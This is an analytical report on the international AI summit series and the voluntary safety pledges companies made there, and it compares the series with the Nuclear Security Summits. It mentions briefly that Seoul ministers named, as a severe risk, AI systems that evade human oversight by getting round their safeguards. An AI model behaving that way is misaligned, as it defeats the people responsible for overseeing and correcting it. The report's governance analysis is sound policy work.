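# AI Summits and Voluntary Pledges: Design and Track Record

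## What summit series and voluntary pledges are meant to do

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). States issue a declaration at each one, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, also made promises about the safety of their most advanced models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in its list of international instruments, describes the summits' output as declarations, voluntary company commitments and a network of government safety institutes. The declarations and commitments are not legally binding, so no company can be fined, and no state taken to court, for breaking them.

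AI changes from month to month, and the pledges made at summits are unenforced. Supporters argue that repeated summits can still influence participants, because people act differently when they know they will have to meet again. They mostly do not claim that a promise restrains anyone by itself.

### The terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems in existence. At the first summit, states also included narrow systems, built for a specific purpose, that could do comparable harm (UK Government, *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The companies at Seoul left narrow systems out of their definition (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Both definitions are relative, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a stronger model. Because the Seoul promises cover only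 frontier models, a signatory whose best model has dropped well behind the leaders arguably has no obligations under them.

A summit series is a set of recurring meetings of leaders or ministers on one subject, each with a host and an outcome document, but with no treaty behind them. This is unusual because states normally found an organisation first and have its secretariat, the permanent staff, convene the meetings, as with the annual climate conferences. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI summits as following the reverse order, with meetings first and any institution later.

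In a pledge-and-review arrangement, each state or company chooses its own commitment and its progress is examined later, with no penalty for failure. Participants make their pledges at the summits and, in theory, have their progress reviewed there too.

### The intended chain of effects

Summit series and voluntary pledges are meant to work as a cycle. Leaders meet, and parties make pledges, act on them and report their progress. Others review the reports, and parties are asked to do more in the next round. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the goal as "largely voluntary agreement" on how to assess and reduce AI risk and how to verify what companies do about it, with regular meetings to check progress. The Nuclear Security Summits and the Paris Agreement on climate rely on versions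 of the same cycle.

Summits involve leaders, even though officials could settle a text among themselves, mainly because a head of government who hosts one wants something to announce. Velasco and colleagues point out that the negotiators who prepare such meetings can use the host's visibility to get commitments from the participants. The pledging step therefore needs a host who cares about the subject and guests with the authority to promise something.

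To lead to action, a pledge needs a deadline and enough detail for someone inside the company or ministry to know what to do. The Seoul pledge had both. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, explaining how it would measure its models' severe risks and what it would do about them. Using the next summit as the deadline was probably the best design choice in the series.

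Reporting depends on participants' willingness to disclose what they have done. The Seoul companies promised to be transparent with the public about how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text does not specify who decides when that exception applies. Review requires reports that outsiders can compare and reviewers with the skill, access and independence to judge them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, are the natural candidates, though Brookings noted in 2024 that they were not regulators.

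The last step, a stronger next round, requires another round on the same subject and someone to carry the findings into it. The early summits did plan further meetings. The states at Bletchley Park said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and in the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the French summit is named as the third gathering. But nobody had the standing job of carrying findings from one summit to the next. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*.

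The chain's length alone is a reason for caution. Its six steps have five handovers between them. If each handover worked 80% of the time, an arbitrary figure used for illustration, and each failed independently, the whole chain would work about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real handovers are not independent, because the host's commitment affects several of them at once. Some benefit also remains when a late step fails. A company that makes its model safer and tells nobody has still made it safer, but others cannot learn from it, and the next round has nothing to build on.

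An early case shows how quickly the chain can fail. At Bletchley Park four major developers agreed to open their systems to government testers before release. In May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) recalled a Politico report from late April that three of the four had yet to give that access. The news came from journalists and not from any review that the summits had set up. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the reply it printed was that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A fresh pledge stood in for an account of the old one. (It is a single press report, made six months after the promise, and it cannot tell us whether access came later.)

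The supporters' evidence that the chain works comes from Velasco and colleagues, who credit the summits' regular schedule with keeping participants accountable. For example, states at Seoul secured promises from companies to present frameworks in Paris. This is evidence that the schedule helped produce a pledge, but they wrote in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, which was the main test of delivery. They also drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, who know the events well but are not neutral about them.

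The same memo mentions two effects that do not depend on the whole chain. It says the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence, and the pledges gave other rule-makers something to build on, such as the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both are plausible, and either could matter even if no government ever reviewed a framework.

### The summits so far

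| Summit | Host | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration of voluntary principles |
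| Geneva, planned for 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that sixteen companies made at Seoul. The UK Government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* shows that others were added to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts both these commitments and the Paris statement among the "voluntary outcomes" of the series.

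Participation in the summits has grown, and their subject has widened from the safety of frontier models to nearly everything AI affects. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended the first summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations supporting the New Delhi text, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the number at 91. Fortune also found the summit week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

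The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, described the summits as moving from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. They are more structured in that hosts now come forward well ahead. For example, the United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). But the gaps between summits have grown, as the table shows, which means a longer wait for any deadline tied to the next summit. A little over six months separated Bletchley Park from Seoul. The next two gaps were nearly nine months and twelve months, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen months if the date in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, still holds.

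### Why governments choose pledges over treaties

Treaties are stronger than informal agreements for many purposes. Charles Lipson (1991) explains in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that treaties make promises more credible because countries stake their reputations on them. States that choose informal agreements give up some of that credibility in return for speed, freedom from ratification (the formal approval of a treaty at home, which in the United States takes two thirds of the Senate) and the chance to modify or even renounce the deal later. States can abuse that flexibility, but it also has a legitimate use when nobody can yet describe a technology's risks with confidence, since a treaty written in 2023 might have set a limit on the wrong quantity.

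The informal agreements Lipson describes are also made with little publicity. AI summits are informal too, but their hosts publicize them as much as they can. A summit can be seen as an attempt to use publicity to recover some of the credibility governments lose by forgoing a treaty, which can work only while people are paying attention.

Companies can sign summit pledges, whereas treaties are made between states, and most organisations that build frontier models are private. Companies have also made voluntary commitments outside these summits. The White House obtained them from seven AI companies in 2023, and the G7 produced a code for developers of advanced models the same year. The Seoul commitments brought together a wider range of organisations than either effort, with Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates signing the same text as the large American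 developers. Velasco writes in *The AI Summit Series* that the Seoul commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a venue centred on states, such as the G7 or the G20, which is too strong if it means that only summits of this kind can get promises from companies.

Voluntary pledges also make it easier for reluctant states to join, fully or in part. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park and attended the Seoul meeting, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai did sign the company pledge, and Brookings reasonably guessed that Beijing had approved this to test the reaction. A treaty would have forced China to either accept or refuse. But states can also stay out of a voluntary agreement with few consequences, as the United States and the United Kingdom did when they declined to sign the Paris declaration, and a text that every state is willing to sign may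 not require much of them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 assessment of AI governance regimes, objects that the companies write the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and revise all of it on their own, and that once one company weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. The Seoul text does allow companies to change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Whether this makes the pledges worthless depends on the alternative. They look weak next to an enforceable treaty, but none was on offer in May 2024, and most signatories would realistically have made no common promise at all.

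### Four tests

To judge such an arrangement one has to keep apart several things that summit communiqués tend to run together. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did political attention last?
2. Were the pledges delivered?
3. Was there an added effect?
4. Was the result enough for the risk?

Attention is the easiest to observe, from who attends, how often they meet, and how much of the agenda still concerns the original subject. Delivery means doing what the pledge says, as shown by evidence that others can check rather than by a company's own assurance.

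Added effect is the part of an action that would not have happened without the pledge or the summit. Nobody can observe what the party would have done anyway, so it can only be estimated, for instance from plans that predate the pledge or from the conduct of similar companies that never signed.

A developer can easily deliver on a pledge that had no added effect. In a hypothetical case, the board of a developer called Corvane approves a safety report in January and schedules its publication for October. In May, Corvane's chief executive pledges at a summit that the company will publish a safety report within the year. The report comes out in October as planned, so Corvane has delivered. The pledge had no added effect, because the report would have come out on the same day without the summit, but an outsider who has not seen the January board minutes will find this very hard to tell.

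Companies at Seoul pledged to produce safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", according to the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju mentioned the framework her company had adopted the year before. The Seoul pledge cannot have led to that framework, but it may have made the framework harder to abandon.

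A pledge can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. Suppose Corvane promises ten outside tests of its models and runs six, but would have run only two without the pledge. It has broken the pledge, but the pledge has still produced four extra tests. A simple count of kept promises would rank this below the October report.

Judging whether the result is enough requires a standard from outside the pledges. The states supplied one at Bletchley Park when they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A summit series could hold leaders' attention, see every pledge delivered and change what companies do, yet still do too little to prevent such harm. The more careful supporters said so from the start. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report commissioned at the first summit, welcomed the company pledges on the day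 they were announced, but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

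## How the AI summits are convened, and whether attention lasted

The AI summits have no charter. Each host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and what text to propose, and has to find the staff to organise the summit. Velasco and colleagues, in a January 2025 memo, grouped these decisions into five categories: host, secretariat, participants, agenda and frequency. Governments have made most of these decisions five times, counting the preparations for Geneva, so some of the consequences are now visible.

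### Volunteer hosts and no permanent staff

Countries volunteer to host the AI summits. The series began with a British invitation, and later hosts have been arranged ad hoc. By contrast, the G7 presidency rotates in a fixed order, and the annual climate conferences have a bidding process.

Even so, an informal pattern has developed in which countries help run the summit before or after their own. Britain helped South Korea run the second summit. India co-chaired the third with France and then hosted the fourth. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). This overlap may have helped carry over the summits' subject matter as well as their logistics. Seoul, with Britain's involvement, kept Bletchley's concern with severe risk. India helped run Paris, where the programme widened, and then widened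 it further at its own summit. But these are only two cases, and much else changed between Seoul and Paris, including the US administration.

Velasco and colleagues anticipated the problem, writing that the first hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI but later hosts might not. They also wanted neutral venues so that all the major AI powers would attend, and Switzerland looks like a better choice than most on that count.

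The series has no permanent staff either. The memo describes three options: a host with a small working group, a core team that stays on from one summit to the next, and an independent secretariat under an international organisation. Every host so far has used something close to the first, which keeps costs low and lets each host shape its own event. An independent secretariat also has a political drawback. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, already runs the secretariat of another AI partnership, but China is not an OECD member and might not trust a summit office there.

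The summits have no office to keep their records, so anyone who wants the declarations has to collect them from the websites of the various governments that signed them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, promised in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to track progress on past and future summit commitments. That would be useful, but the Partnership cannot require governments to answer its questions, and some of its founders are among the companies whose pledges it would be tracking.

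### Who came

The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to send ministers to the first day at Bletchley Park, and all of them signed the declaration. On the second day, which was much smaller, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China took part in the first day but not in the second day's session.

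Seoul kept this shape, except that the leaders met by video. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, and the next day 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the same 28 guests came to both summits, but the signatures differ. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) lacks Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration that October. China's absence from the ministers' statement is more significant than its absence from the leaders' text, because China had never been in the leaders' group but had signed the equivalent of the ministers' statement six months before and had representatives at the Seoul meeting.

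France changed the summit format. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* invitations to about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, including heads of government, chief executives, campaigners and artists, with two official days inside a week of side events. The organisers also prepared more than their predecessors are known to have done. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, made on behalf of the Indian and French governments, describes a working group on governance that the two governments chaired. The group, which included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, met for seven months to map the field and look for points of consensus.

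By the New Delhi summit, attendance had grown to hundreds of thousands of people, with representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

### Who signed

The United States and the United Kingdom signed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but refused in Paris. They seem to have had different reasons, as the British apparently wanted more governance in the text and the Americans probably wanted less. Washington gave no reason at first, and Reuters reported only that, according to the British prime minister's spokesperson, the UK would sign what was "in the UK's national interest". A British government spokesperson then complained, in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, that the text was short on practical content and on global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had asked in his Paris speech for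 as few obstacles to AI companies as possible. An analysis on eTrade for all contrasts this with the statement, whose drafters had been sharply critical of AI monopolies.

China signed in Paris. The total number of signatories is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58 countries, Climate Action gives 61 plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag gives 64 signatories of all kinds. Late signatures and different ways of counting organisations could explain why the figures vary.

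Published counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers run from 88 to 92 because countries kept joining, and each count was correct on its day. On 21 February 2026 the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. These are the 88 in Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Bangladesh joined next, and the copy of the declaration posted by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, AI Impact Summit (2026), has 89 names. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the number to 91 by 24 February, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia. The figure to use is therefore 92 endorsers, of which 90 are states.

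The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Of the 29 parties that signed at Bletchley Park, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have all signed the same summit declaration only twice, the first at Bletchley Park and the fourth at New Delhi.

### What they signed

At Bletchley Park, the states wrote about a specific class of AI system. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and warned of harm from people deliberately misusing a model and from developers failing to keep one under control. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the first summit unique because its organisers took seriously, at least by implication, the idea that companies might build artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly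 human-level abilities.

In Seoul the ministers were even more specific. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that they described an AI system that helps "non-state actors" to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by getting round its safeguards. They also came closer than states have at any other summit in the series to setting themselves follow-up work. They agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risk, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said they would develop proposals for assessing such risks over the coming months, ahead of the French summit.

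The French hosts called their meeting an "action" summit and added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. Safety remained on the agenda in a track called "Trust". The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mainly about bridging digital divides, the United Nations' development goals and a diverse AI industry. The participants also called for safe AI, but "safe" comes fifth in a list of seven adjectives, after open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. The summit's more tangible products were about energy, such as an observatory at the International Energy Agency to gather data on AI's electricity use.

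The Indian government organised its summit around seven themes, called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The declaration has a matching voluntary product for most of them, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. The signatories "take note" of several of these products, which is diplomatic wording that signals neither approval nor disapproval.

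The change is clear in a sentence of the New Delhi Declaration that closely resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 states affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting plurals and "risk-based". The words "risk", "safety", "frontier" and "harm" do not occur in the New Delhi Declaration. Word counts can miss dangers described in other terms, but the New Delhi text has no passage on weapons, loss of control or catastrophe in any terms. The closest is a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, in which the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

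### Which kinds of attention lasted

| Measure | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 28 | About the same | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Countries signing | 28 | 27 (ministers' text) | 58 or 61 | 90 |
| US, UK, China | All signed | US and UK signed | China signed | All signed |
| Severe risk in the text | Catastrophic harm | Weapons, escape from oversight | Safety as one aim of several | None |
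| Months since last summit | – | 6½ | Nearly 9 | 12 |

Attendance and signatures grew, the gaps between meetings lengthened, and the treatment of severe risk shrank to nothing.

The rank of attendees is harder to compare across summits. Bletchley Park and Seoul both had a session for leaders, but Seoul's was held by video call, which takes less commitment than travelling. Heads of government and the American vice-president attended the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues observed that some countries send a head of state and others a junior official, and that this uneven attendance can look like uneven commitment. The G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC avoid the problem by making clear that they expect leaders to attend. The AI summits have no such expectation, so a change in rank from one to the next may reflect the host's diplomatic influence more than governments' interest in AI.

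A declaration is also an imperfect measure of what a meeting paid attention to. Officials and researchers who care about severe risk still met at the later summits, and in Paris they had their own track. But they no longer had a statement from their leaders that they could use at home.

### Was breadth bought with focus?

One simple reading of the table is that the hosts let more countries in and the text got weaker to suit them. This reading has some merit, because everyone has to accept a consensus text and each extra signatory adds a government that can object. Velasco and colleagues warned early on that universal participation risked watered-down outcomes.

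But the timing does not fit very well, because the agenda began to widen before the guest list did. The Bletchley Declaration already has passages on bias, privacy and development, and in Seoul the organisers put "innovation and inclusivity" next to safety in the title. The leaders there called for bridging digital divides between countries, which became the main theme of New Delhi. Yet the Seoul ministers' language on severe risk was sharper than Bletchley's. A text can evidently cover a wide agenda and still be specific about weapons, at least in a group of under 30.

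Newcomers did not outvote the original members. Nearly all the Bletchley signatories accepted the New Delhi text, though any of them could have declined, as Britain and the United States had in Paris. The French programme also took shape months before the signing. The main cause was probably the host's choice of subject, which the size of the meeting made harder to reverse. This is only a judgement, because there have been just four summits, each with a different lead host and under different political conditions. A large summit with a narrow agenda would be a better test, but nobody has held one.

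Supporters of breadth also have a serious case. Three African countries signed at Bletchley Park, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. Most governments do not have a company that builds frontier models, and for many of them the pressing problem is that their citizens cannot afford to use such models or lack the electricity and computers to run them. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) sums up its aim as "AI for All", based on equity, access and cooperation. Legitimacy is another reason for breadth. If a few rich states write the rules for a technology that affects everyone, other states have little reason to follow them, and some of those states may one day host the data centres or the developers.

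*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* goes further and welcomes the move away from "theoretical hazards", which is a weaker argument. A country without an AI industry is exposed to pandemics and large cyberattacks like any other, and it has less influence over the companies whose models might contribute to them. Its government has good reason to want severe risk on the agenda along with access, and a summit can include that country and still discuss severe risk.

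Judging by Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, the later summits were less broad than their attendance figures suggest. According to the paper, civil society groups attended but were pushed into last-day slots in out-of-the-way rooms. It asks the Swiss hosts to involve such groups in designing the agenda and to help participants with visas and the cost of staying in Geneva, one of the most expensive cities in the world.

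### The Oxford Martin proposals

In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify for it by their AI capabilities, expert talent, regulation or jurisdiction over leading developers, and the leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, with many participants and an agenda that the host could set freely. They recommended that leaders who wanted to issue political declarations focus on Track 1.

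The idea has precedent, because Bletchley Park and Seoul had already combined a larger meeting of ministers with a smaller one of leaders. The important difference is that China, which was outside the leaders' group at both summits, is one of the 16 possible members the memo lists for Track 1, alongside the United States, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates.

The other proposals concern continuity:

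- A small core team would stay on from summit to summit, and the host would add its own people.
- The last, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" on a plan covering several years, much as three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme.
- Countries would bid to host, with some rotation between regions, and Track 1 members would choose among them two years ahead.
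- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits, to follow new developments and check progress on earlier commitments.
- The organisers would keep in regular contact with the United Nations and with the network of government AI safety institutes.

The interim meetings matter most for voluntary pledges, since they would provide a regular occasion to ask what had become of the last round. The scheme's weak point is that hosts would keep final authority over what their summit delivers, so a host that disliked the shared plan could mostly ignore it. The memo's reason is that leaders put effort into summits they can shape, and a rigid structure might weaken the political will the series depends on. That is plausible, but the plan would then hold only as long as successive hosts agreed with it.

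Choosing members would also be awkward. The memo concedes that it is not straightforward to decide which countries count as AI leaders, and whoever is left out will resent it. Two contributors worked at Google DeepMind, a developer that would presumably gain a seat, though the memo states that not every author supports every recommendation.

Eighteen months later, Velasco and colleagues reviewed what had come of their recommendations. They credited the series with wider participation, the New Delhi Declaration and the announcement of hosts through 2028. Announcing hosts early is the closest governments have come to following the advice. The United Arab Emirates' turn became public about two years in advance, though members did not vote on it. The co-chairing of Geneva also brings together the current and next hosts, two of the three members of a troika. Velasco and colleagues again called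 for the two tracks, a lasting secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings, and argued that the lack of structure limits the series' long-term effect on policy. Their criticism is to be expected, since they are judging governments against their own recommendations, but nothing in the Swiss preparations so far contradicts it.

### Preparing for Geneva

According to BAKOM, the Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Neither priority mentions frontier AI, and "use" refers more to the people who apply AI than to the companies that develop it, where Bletchley's signatories saw the danger. But the Swiss describe the framework as open to new developments, so severe risk could return to the agenda under the second priority if a large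 participant pressed for it.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations, shape the summit's direction and recruit participants. Gianotti is a physicist who ran the particle research centre CERN from 2016 to 2025. Her background is relevant because governments depend on scientists to tell them what is dangerous about AI, and few jobs are better training in getting rival states to share a technical project than running CERN.

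A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. An earlier consultation combined a roundtable with 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive, and its organisers sent their report to a Swiss government platform on 13 April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026), the roundtable took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Participants probably spoke more freely as a result, but the report cannot show which governments support which ideas. The organisers describe it as a collection of recurring themes, not a representative survey. Neither the consultation nor the Road to Geneva series is the interim technical meeting that the Oxford Martin memo described, where officials would review the previous year's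 promises.

### The other rooms

In their first memo, Velasco and colleagues feared that parallel forums would draw attention away from the summits. Many such forums met in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue in July, covers several, including the G7 summit at Évian in France and China's World AI Conference. The G7 is a small group of rich democracies, so China is not a member. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as open to developing countries in particular, the same countries India aimed its summit at.

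The largest newcomer is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. More than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants attended, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Two other big UN technology events took place in Geneva the same week. At the opening, the Secretary-General called for a global system of AI governance.

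At the time of the New Delhi summit, one could fairly argue that countries of the Global South needed the summits because no other forum on AI would include them all. The UN now has a forum with nearly twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi text, and it has a better claim to speak for everyone. A second universal meeting on AI in general would add little to that. A smaller meeting on frontier systems would add more, since the memo found no other forum with that as its main subject. The hosts of the Geneva summit seem to be planning another broad meeting, in the same city as the UN's and eleven months after it.

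Meanwhile, the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers have begun to talk directly. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, and that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone".

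Both countries had endorsed the New Delhi text seven months earlier, although it did not address risk. By the autumn, a lack of concern in either government could hardly explain that omission. They may prefer to discuss dangerous systems without other countries present. A bilateral channel suits an emergency, which 90 states cannot manage by consensus, but it excludes other countries that an incident might affect, as well as Britain, France and every other country with its own developers or testing bodies.

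The channel is also still mostly an announcement. Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House expects the dialogue's next meeting by November 2026, seven months before the Geneva summit opens.

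## The Nuclear Security Summits, from first meeting to last

Governments are still holding the AI summits, so nobody knows what will remain when they stop. The Nuclear Security Summits, which also dealt with a technology risk, ended in 2016, so researchers can study both what they achieved and what came after.

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, in order to prevent nuclear terrorism. According to Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, the chief obstacle to building a crude nuclear device is getting enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union had sold HEU-fuelled research reactors around the world, and in the early 1990s more than fifty countries held over a kilogram of either material. Between 1993 and 2013 the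 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed sixteen cases of people illegally possessing HEU or plutonium. No terrorist had set off a nuclear device, so the nuclear summits, like the later AI summit at Bletchley Park, were about a catastrophe that had not happened.

American planners first wanted to invite about 20 countries, according to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The list grew to 47 countries, 38 of which sent a head of state or government.

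| Summit | Countries | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | A work plan and national pledges |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | Joint pledges and progress reports |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | A joint pledge to follow IAEA guidance |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | Plans for handing the work over |

### How the parts worked

Each government appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who negotiated for months before the summit, with help from "sous-sherpas" and "yaks". In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), the White House credits this network with much of the series' success. The AI summits have no close equivalent, as each host assembles its own team.

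The sherpas' main text was the communiqué, which every participant had to accept. Arguments over nuclear disarmament delayed agreement on the 2012 text until days before the summit. The promises in these texts included qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "technically and economically feasible". Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, found that these qualifiers made the promises hard to track.

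The organisers avoided the need for consensus by asking each leader to bring a "house gift", a pledge by a single state that no other state had to agree to. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and Norway promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years. In the Belfer Center's *Progress at The Hague Nuclear Security Summit*, the Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn compared the pressure this created to cleaning the house when friends are coming to dinner, since leaders push their officials before a summit for something worth announcing.

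From 2012, groups of states also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", which any participant could start. Groups of three to 35 countries signed 13 baskets in Seoul and 14 in The Hague, and more than half of the Hague baskets updated ones from Seoul. Counts for 2016 range from 13 to 21, perhaps because many of those baskets also built on older ones. Some baskets were precise, such as a plan by European producers to stop using highly enriched uranium in medical isotope production by 2015, subject to regulators' approval. Others mostly expressed support for a topic.

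Reporting was the most contentious part. At a sherpa meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010, some officials proposed a common format for reporting what each country had done about its pledges. Others resisted, and the sherpas agreed only that countries would report in any form they liked. Cann objected that countries could then write about their strengths and leave out the rest. Even so, more than 90 per cent of participants published reports in 2012 and 2014 (Cann, Davenport and Parker, *The Nuclear Security Summit*, 2016). Only Egypt reported in neither year. Publishing reports was a real change for the many governments that had treated secrecy as part of security. At the last summit, in 2016, a group of 17 states produced a suggested reporting template.

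### Japan's Fast Critical Assembly

The Fast Critical Assembly is a research facility at Tokai in Japan, in use since 1967, where scientists study the cores of fast reactors. It held 331 kg of plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States and Japan to remove plutonium and HEU* (2014). Britain had supplied 236 kg of it, the United States 93 kg and France 2 kg. The facility also held a large stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Bunn ranked the plutonium and HEU among the most dangerous materials in any country without nuclear weapons.

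On 24 March 2014, in The Hague, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and President Obama pledged to "remove and dispose" of all of the material (White House, 2014). On 1 April 2016 they announced that the removal was complete, well ahead of schedule (White House, *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan*, 2016). The White House put the total at over 500 kg, the largest removal of civilian material by any country in the summit series.

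World Nuclear News' *Japanese research reactor materials arrive in USA* (2016) reported that the material had reached two American sites by June. The uranium went into storage in Tennessee until technicians could dilute it enough to make it useless for weapons. The plutonium went to South Carolina and still needed to be diluted and packed before burial in a New Mexico repository that had been closed since two accidents in early 2014. The two governments had therefore completed the removal but not the disposal. Although the parties to the pledge announced the removal themselves, the evidence for it is good because half a tonne of bomb material had to be physically delivered to the receiving sites.

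It is harder to tell whether the summit caused the removal. The plutonium agreement had become public in January 2014, two months before the leaders made their pledge, and the March announcement added the HEU. Officials may have reached the January agreement because the summit was coming, or they may have been ready anyway and held the formal announcement until The Hague. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, an American programme that had been removing such material since 2004, carried out the transport.

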